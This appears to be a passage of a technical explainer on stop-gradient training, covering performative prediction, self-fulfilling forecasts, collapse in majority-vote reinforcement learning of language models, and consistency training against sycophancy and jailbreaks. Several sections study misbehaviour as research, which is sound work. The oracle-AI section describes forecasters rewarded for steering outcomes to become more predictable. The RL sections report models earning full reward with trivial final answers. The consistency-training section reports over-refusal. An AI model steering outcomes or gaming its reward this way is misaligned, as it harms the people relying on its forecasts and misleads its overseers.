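The sum w₁² + w₂² never changes, so every run stays on a circle around the origin. The solutions lie on the curve w₁w₂ = s, where the smallest sum is 2s, not s as Ninou and colleagues state. For s = 1, a run that starts with a sum below 2 therefore never reaches a solution and circles forever. From (1.5, −1.5), the version with the reversed weight goes round the origin and reaches zero error at about (−0.48, −2.07), whereas gradient descent goes straight to the origin, where the gradient vanishes, and gets stuck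 with a loss of ½.

In large linear networks, the outcome depends on which layer has the reversed signs and on the network's shape. If the updates to some of the weights into the hidden layer are reversed, the solutions become unstable once the number of inputs exceeds about 0.3 times the number of hidden neurons, almost regardless of how many weights are affected. If the reversed updates are in the readout layer, the fraction of weights affected matters much more, and the solutions can be stable only if it is at most half.

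Past these limits, reversals in the hidden layer make the weights move chaotically and ruin performance. With reversals in the readout layer, however, a student that started almost exactly at an unstable solution left it, passed through a spike in the loss, and reached another solution with low error. Ninou and colleagues rescaled the weights after every pass through the data to keep these simulations stable, so the runs don't show whether the weights would otherwise have grown without limit.

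A small amount of curl can also speed up learning. Ninou and colleagues found that in nonlinear networks with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, reversing one readout weight out of 1,010 parameters made the test error fall faster than under gradient descent. The advantage grew with more training data and shrank as more weights were reversed, though it persisted with up to half the readout layer reversed. It disappeared when the teacher computed a complicated enough function.

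Here the benefit does come from the curl, because the fixed points are the same with and without it. Rotation probably carries the weights past a saddle that slows gradient descent, as in the two-weight example. Ninou and colleagues analysed stability only near the fixed points, so they haven't proved that this explains the speed-up in nonlinear networks. They also tested only small networks with a single output and random inputs.

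## What happens when a model's predictions change what they predict?

In BYOL and TD learning, the target moves because the network helps to compute it. A target can also move because people react to what the model predicts. If a bank's model predicts that a customer will probably default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of such cases, in which the data depend on the model in use.

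Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. The expected loss then has two slots, like the losses in the first section:

F(a, b) = E[ℓ(z; a)], with z drawn from D(b)

Here a is the model being scored and b is the model that shaped the data. Ordinary retraining collects data under the current model and fits a new model to them, as if the data would stay the same. It adjusts a while holding b constant, so it applies a stop-gradient to the model's effect on the data. The code doesn't need an explicit sg, because software can't differentiate through the way a bank's customers, for example, respond to the model.

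The problem now has two different kinds of solution. A model θ is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it causes, meaning that a = θ minimizes F(a, θ). Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model. A performative optimum minimizes the nominal loss F(θ, θ), which includes the model's effect on the data.

### A forecast that changes the odds

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for some event, and the event then happens with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The forecaster's loss is the squared error. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

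(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. With q = f(p), the sum simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p. The full gradient is therefore 0.1 everywhere, and gradient descent on the sum lowers p to 0.

With q held constant, the derivative is 2(p − f(p)), or p − 0.4. Training then settles at p = 0.4, where the forecast is correct.

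| Training | Forecast | True chance | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Stop-gradient | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The forecast of 0 is wrong, but it has the lower loss because it makes the event rarer and so easier to predict. Making the event rarer would be good if it were a bank run and bad if it were a patient's recovery, but the loss is the same in both cases.

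Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. A scoring rule, such as squared error, is strictly proper if only the honest forecast scores best when forecasts don't influence outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule sometimes scores an inaccurate forecast above the only accurate one. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

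With two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but only if it penalizes the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes and squared-error scoring, the best-scoring probabilities were on average a distance of 0.10 from the true ones.

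### Which training schemes lead to accurate forecasts?

A forecast p is accurate once announced if f(p) = p, meaning p is a fixed point of f. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, these fixed points are exactly the performatively stable forecasts. Whether training reaches one depends on the slope of f and on how far each update moves the forecast.

Complete retraining replaces p with f(p). In the example, a forecast that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.3, then 0.35, halving its distance from 0.4 each time. Retraining converges from any nearby start if the slope of f at the fixed point is between −1 and 1. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small stop-gradient steps converge if the slope is below 1, however negative it is.

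A traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts, because a warning of congestion sends drivers elsewhere. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a traffic jam makes the true probability 1 − p. Starting from a forecast of 0.2, complete retraining moves it to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and so on forever, while stop-gradient steps of size 0.1 move it to 0.32, then 0.39, and on toward the fixed point at 0.5.

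With more than two outcomes, the update under squared error is proportional to f(p) − p. It passes the symmetry test only if the derivative matrix of f is symmetric, at least for changes that keep the probabilities adding up to 1. There is no reason to expect people's reactions to forecasts to have this symmetry, so this training generally doesn't descend any loss either.

Treutlein and Hudson also cover several other schemes:

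| Scheme | Where it leads | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Complete retraining | Fixed point | Slope between −1 and 1 there, start nearby |
| Small stop-gradient steps | Fixed point | Slope below 1 there, start nearby |
| Gradient steps on the average of all past losses | Fixed point | Training converges to a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 |
| No-regret learning | Average error falls to zero | Bounded scores and a continuous f |
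| Prediction market | Close to a fixed point | Every trader is small |
| Trying out forecasts and keeping those that score well | Performative optimum | The search succeeds |

In practice, a forecaster learns from single outcomes and doesn't know f. Each single-outcome gradient treats the outcome as given, so the average of these gradients is the stop-gradient update. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues prove in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that training on one example at a time converges to a stable point when the model's influence is weak enough.

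No-regret learning compares a forecaster's score with the best score anyone could have expected on the same outcomes. It treats those outcomes as given, even though the forecaster influenced them. Low regret therefore requires only accuracy, and the forecasts may keep moving among several fixed points.

In the market model, the chance of the event depends on the average forecast, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. A trader with a small share can do little to make the event more predictable and gains more from being accurate. Suppose the chance is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the average forecast. A single trader with all the capital announces 0. Two equal traders both announce 0.30, when the true chance is 0.35, and a hundred equal traders announce about 0.399.

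The last row of the table shows how training can bypass the stop-gradient. A policy-gradient method, for example, samples forecasts at random and reinforces the ones that scored well. This includes forecasts that scored well by changing the world, even though no gradient passed through the world. A developer who trains many models and keeps the best scorers selects for such forecasts too. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) adds that a model may search for forecasts with a high expected score, or may learn from historical data it couldn't influence and then behave differently when it can influence outcomes.

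### Several fixed points, or none

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This function has three fixed points. Its slope is 0.4 at p = 0.1, about 1.2 at p = 0.6 and 0.64 at p = 0.9, so the outer two attract training and the middle one repels it.

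| Forecast | True chance of a run | Expected loss | Under stop-gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Attracts |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | Repels |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Attracts |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | Moves to 0.9 |

A forecaster who starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one who starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. Both forecasts are accurate and have the same loss, but the bank probably survives under the first and probably fails under the second. Announcing that a bank run will definitely happen gives the lowest loss, because the announcement makes a run almost certain.

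If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. But decisions often depend on thresholds, which can leave f with no fixed point. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% is far too high because it triggers the extra care, and a forecast of 20% is far too low because the patient doesn't get that care.

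Complete retraining alternates between these two forecasts, and on average 55% of the patients die. With small steps, the forecast hovers around 70%. The upward and downward steps balance when the forecast is above the threshold about two sevenths of the time, so about 70% of the patients die. The forecasts then look right on average, although each patient's real risk was either 90% or 20%. The performative optimum is a forecast of exactly 70%. At that forecast, no one gets the extra care, and 90% die. Any forecast above 70% would bring the death rate down to 20%, but it would be far too high.

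### Are self-fulfilling forecasts safe?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed oracle AI, a system that only makes predictions and doesn't act on goals of its own. But training a powerful oracle to reach a performative optimum would reward it for making the world more predictable. Hudson notes that in the worst case this could threaten human survival, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

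Treutlein and Hudson give two reasons to prefer an oracle that treats outcomes as fixed. First, its forecasts match its beliefs, so people can base decisions on them and can try to use the oracle only where there is a single, safe fixed point. Second, it doesn't choose among fixed points to improve its score. The one it reaches depends on its starting point and the details of the training method. In the bank example, such an oracle could settle on either 0.1 or 0.9, while one that fully optimized its score would always announce a run.

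But accuracy doesn't make an outcome good, as the forecast of 0.9 shows. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also describes predictors that shape the data, yet whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A forecaster's accuracy therefore can't rule out that it influences what it predicts.

A stop-gradient also doesn't guarantee that the system won't steer outcomes. To find a fixed point, a forecast that stays true after people read it, a capable system may have to work out how they would react to many possible forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that such an oracle may optimize outcomes to reach a fixed point, with possibly bad consequences. Even if training rewards only accuracy, the trained model may optimize for something else in new situations. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest oracles predict only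 things they can't influence, and that a stop-gradient is preferable when influence is unavoidable. That comparison seems right, provided nothing else in the training process rewards influence.

In the hospital example, one could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. A single forecaster still has a reason to exaggerate the risk of death under extra care, because a 90% death rate is easier to predict than a 20% one. Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other. A more predictable outcome then improves everyone's score equally, so the gains cancel. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium under this scheme, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they really prefer. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

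### How much influence is too much?

Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for retraining to converge. It combines three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters. The distance between distributions is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the parameters or the data.
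- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss in any direction.

Retraining two different models multiplies the distance between them by at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, the models move closer together, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. The forecasting example has ε = 0.5 and β = γ = 2, so ρ = 0.5, which matches the halving seen earlier. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable point is close to the optimum when the influence is weak. In the example, their bound on the distance between the two is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4.

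When ρ is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that repeated gradient steps can also fail, whatever the step sizes. Small steps still converge in the traffic forecast, where ρ = 1, because ρ measures how strongly the data react to the predictions but not in which direction.

Adding a penalty that increases the curvature γ can bring ρ below 1, but it also moves the stable point, as it did in TD learning. If we add (p − ½)² to the loss in the forecasting example, training settles at a forecast of about 0.47, although the true chance is 0.43.

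The failure of retraining doesn't rule out another method that could find a stable point. However, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. The standard example is a network of one-way roads, too large to list, where each junction has at most one road in and one road out. Given a junction where a road starts, the task is to find another junction where some road starts or ends. There must be one, because the road can't continue forever or loop back to its start. Following the road always works but may take exponentially many steps. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for one of them would give a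 fast method for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium, where no player in a game can gain by changing strategy alone, is also PPAD-complete. Nobody knows a fast method for any PPAD-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

The core of the proof is short. Let deploying the model x produce the data point g(x), and let the loss be half the squared distance between x and the data. Retraining then replaces x with g(x), and ρ is the largest factor by which g stretches distances. Now take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and set

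g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

Then g(x) − x = λ(T(x) − x), so g and T have the same fixed points. With a small λ, g moves points very little and ρ is barely above 1, but finding a stable point is as hard as before. Because g(x) − x shrinks in proportion to λ, one has to solve the new problem more precisely. For a tolerance of 0.001, the proof gives hard cases with ρ of about 1.07.

When ρ is much closer to 1, exceeding it by no more than roughly the fourth power of the tolerance, an algorithm by Anagnostides and colleagues quickly finds an approximately stable point. They also prove, without any assumption about PPAD, that above the threshold an algorithm whose only information comes from deploying models and seeing what retraining returns needs, in the worst case, a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

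These are worst cases, and a particular system may settle quickly. For a single probability, a stable value is easy to find at any strength of influence if f is continuous and one can observe f(p), by repeatedly halving the interval in which f(p) − p changes sign. With as few as two parameters, finding a stable point can be PPAD-hard, but only if the tolerance is exponentially small. At a fixed tolerance, the hard cases need many parameters, though the parameters can affect one another in simple ways. The proof works even when g(x) = x − λ(Ax + b) for a fixed matrix A and vector b, with each parameter confined between 0 and 1. If A were symmetric, small stop-gradient steps would be gradient descent on a quadratic function, which finds an approximate resting point in a reasonable number of steps. So unless every problem in PPAD is easy, the hard cases must include updates that fail the symmetry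 test.

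## Does label-free training of language models reach its trivial solutions?

Developers train language models to reason by rewarding answers that match a known solution. When nobody can check the answers, training can instead reward those that match the model's most common answer to the same question. The most common answer is usually right more often than a single attempt, because wrong answers tend to vary while correct ones coincide. But a model could also earn the full reward by answering "1" to every question.

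### What the update leaves out

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, have a model write 64 solutions to each problem and take the most common final answer as the label. A solution gets a reward r of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if not. A basic policy-gradient update then moves the parameters along the average of

(r(y) − r̄) ∇log π(y)

where π(y) is the model's probability of writing solution y and r̄ is the average reward. Only π gets differentiated. To the software, r is a plain number that came from counting votes. But the votes come from the model, so changing the parameters changes r too. The update is therefore a semi-gradient of the expected reward, and the nominal loss is minus that reward.

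How much this omits depends on the voting rule. Suppose first that an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. If answer i has probability pᵢ, the expected reward is Σ pᵢpᵢ, where one factor is the probability of giving the answer and the other is its reward. The update differentiates only the first factor, and since the two are identical, it is exactly half the full gradient, as in SimSiam without its predictor. This also holds for a whole network trained on many problems.

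With a majority vote over very many samples, a small change to the parameters doesn't change the winner, so the omitted term is zero except at a tie. The term also averages to zero with three votes and two possible answers. With five votes and three possible answers, the update (without r̄) narrowly fails the symmetry test. When the answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two cross derivatives for the first two answers' scores are −0.1013 and −0.1024.

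In these simple cases, majority-vote training comes close to climbing its own reward, and the blocked gradient offers no obvious protection against trivial solutions. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, come nearest to a general analysis. They model training on a single problem as a flow with the reward held fixed. They prove that, for the agreement reward plus a term that spreads out the probabilities, this flow climbs a single function, but note that a network need not climb it. Neither this paper nor the others on majority-vote training apply the symmetry test to a full language model, where the optimizer and the usual rescaling of rewards could add asymmetry.

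Even exact gradient ascent would not guarantee a particular endpoint, because the reward is highest whenever the model is certain of its answer to each problem, whether the answers are all correct, all wrong or all the same.

### Early gains, later collapse

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions without the answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The trained model's single answers were right more often than the original model's majority-vote answers, so the model did more than learn to reproduce those answers.

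One reason is that a wrong label can still give correct rewards. Early in training on the AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most did not match the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) adds that errors do little harm when they point in different directions on different problems. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels left the direction of the update unchanged. Rewards that favour the same kind of response on every problem did worse.

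Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model for longer. On each of three training sets, training on majority votes roughly doubled the model's accuracy on other tests, and at first accuracy rose about as fast as with true labels. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell as the self-assigned reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem shown in the paper with unrelated text and a final answer of 1.

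*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows the same failure in a smaller model trained on science questions. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to both a problem about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel, and earned the full reward, even though it had derived the correct answers in its reasoning.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether better settings would prevent this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five label-free rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and the most stable settings only delayed the decline until about step 1,000. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, while rewarding low uncertainty per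 token made them repetitive.

The number of training problems made a much bigger difference:

| Model | Training problems | What happened under majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 (AIME 2024) | Settled on one answer per problem, accuracy held |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12,000 (MATH) | Matched true labels, fell after more than two passes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 17,000 (DAPO) | Peaked at 400–600 steps, then collapsed |
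| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 from DAPO | Stable for 600 steps |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 512 or more from DAPO | Reward rose while accuracy fell |

The last two rows come from runs by He and colleagues with the same batch size and number of steps. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems on three random seeds. The runs with 32 problems never collapsed, and those with 512 always did. In another run, they chose 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers but still improved on other tests.

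### Certainty about one problem

The model can come to give the same answer each time it sees a particular problem, or the same answer to all problems. The first happens readily. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) and He and colleagues both prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the probability of the leading answer goes to 1 whether or not it is correct. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the number of distinct answers per problem fell quickly under majority voting.

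This kind of collapse doesn't have to lower accuracy. Hwang and Hwang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 problems from MATH-500, half of which started with a wrong leading answer. In the runs without any countermeasure, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer by step 200. A bonus for rare answers cut this to at most 2%. But the bonus also gave up most of the gain in accuracy:

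| | Single attempt correct | At least one of 32 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – |
| Majority vote | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% |

So certainty helps when the model has to answer once, and variety helps when something else can pick out the correct attempt.

Their theory has the same structure as the two-weight model with weight decay. Suppose training adds a pull of strength c toward giving all n answers equal probability. Below c = 1/n, only policies with one leading answer are stable, and above c = n/(4(n − 1)), only the uniform policy is. For ten answers, these limits are 0.10 and 0.28. Between the limits, the outcome depends on the starting point. For example, with c = 0.2 and the other nine answers equally likely, a leading answer that starts above about 24% settles at 76%, and one that starts below that falls to 10%. Because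 the pull treats all answers alike, it can't make a correct answer overtake a wrong leader in this single-problem model.

### Why every problem gets the same answer

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the second kind of collapse by the parameters that problems share. In the simplest version, each of N problems has two possible answers, and the model's preference between them on problem i is

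zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. If p is the probability of the first answer, three votes push zᵢ on average in proportion to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which favours whichever answer already leads. If half the problems lean each way, their pushes on v cancel. But random sampling soon tips v slightly to one side. Problems that are still undecided, with less than about 79% confidence, then push v further to that side, while confident problems resist.

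The outcome is a race. Each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, so with more problems each one takes longer to become confident, while the imbalance in v grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. In Ding's simulations, all the problems end up with the same answer once

λ²N ln(F*/F₀)

exceeds about 2.6, where F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value of F and F₀ is its value at the start. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts with 62% confidence, this happens at about 500 problems. (I.e. the right order of magnitude for He and colleagues' result, but only because λ = 0.1 is a convenient choice. Nobody has measured λ in their models.)

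This account does not depend on a missing gradient. With three votes and two answers, Ding's equations without noise are exact gradient ascent on the expected reward. The balanced and collapsed states both end up with the full reward, and the race determines which one training reaches.

Ding also tested the explanation in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The collapse disappeared entirely when Ding changed the output layer so that training couldn't push all answers the same way, and it returned when the shared direction was restored. Forecasts of which runs would collapse, based on the network's initial state, were right no more often than always predicting collapse. Adding a bonus for using all answers equally often across problems didn't prevent collapse, because the network then collapsed along a different shared direction.

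*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also attributes the problem to shared parameters, and proposes blocking the gradient through the final answer's tokens so that the reward trains only the reasoning. This approach would fit the model that worked out the right answers but then wrote 0 as its final answer.

### Consistency training against flattery and jailbreaks

Language models often give a good answer to a plain question but a bad one when the user adds an opinion or a trick. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train the model to treat the second prompt, which they call wrapped, like the first, which they call clean. They do this in two ways. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's response to the clean prompt and trains it to give the same response to the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT)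 matches the network's internal activations h instead, with the loss

‖h_θ(wrapped) − sg(h_init(clean))‖²

averaged over layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

The subscript "init" means that the targets come from the model as it was before training. BCT also generates its responses once, in advance. Because the targets are fixed, both methods are ordinary gradient descent, and a constant response or activation is not a minimum when the clean prompts have different targets. If the targets came from the current model, constant activations would bring the ACT loss to zero, but Irpan and colleagues report no run with such targets.

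They trained separate models against flattery and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent, are:

| | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| Jailbreaks that worked (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 77.9 |
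| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

This model's resistance to flattery improved only slightly because it was already high. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, improved from 67.8% to about 80% with either method and kept its general knowledge.

In the last two rows, BCT seems to have moved the model partway toward a different trivial solution, which is to refuse everything. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases in which the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the wrapped one, so every target was a refusal. A frozen target rules out a constant output only if the targets vary, and a model that refused everything would fit these data fairly well. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the drop to how they selected the training settings, and expect that adding harmless requests to the data would fix it. Both tests of harmless requests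 are small, at about 100 prompts each.

### Comparison with image encoders

| Training | Target comes from | Is the average update a gradient? | Is a constant output optimal? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | Current encoder | No | Yes | Useful features |
| SimSiam without predictor | Current encoder | Yes | Yes | Collapse |
| Majority vote, many problems | Current model | Exactly or nearly, in simple cases | Yes | Gains, then collapse |
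| Majority vote, few problems | Current model | Exactly or nearly, in simple cases | Yes | Gains that last |
| Majority vote, stored labels | Initial model | Yes | No | Gains that last |
| BCT and ACT | Initial model | Yes | Not if targets vary | More consistent, some over-refusal |

The fifth row is another experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, who trained on majority answers computed once with the original model. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with continually updated votes. This is good evidence that the changing labels cause the collapse, but it doesn't show why, because freezing the labels both makes the update a true gradient and stops a constant answer from earning the full reward. The second effect is probably the reason, since the updated votes already give nearly a true gradient in the simple cases.

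The number of problems is the best-supported cause of collapse, because He and colleagues varied it while keeping the reward, batch size and number of steps the same. Every run omitted the gradient term, so the omission can't explain why only some collapsed. Ding's intervention on the shared direction provides equally direct evidence, but only from a small network. The evidence on the starting model is weaker. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions lasted the whole run, but these models differ in many ways. Shafayat and colleagues also avoided collapse for three passes by training only on the easiest third of DAPO, which fits Ding's prediction that confident models resist collapse.

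In image encoders, blocking the gradient matters because of the predictor. Majority voting has no equivalent of the predictor, since the same model produces the answers and the votes, and none of these experiments adds one. The nearest parallel is Co-Rewarding. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it takes labels from a slowly updated copy of the model and also compares answers across related questions. BYOL failed without a predictor even though it used a slowly updated copy, so the copy alone may only delay collapse.
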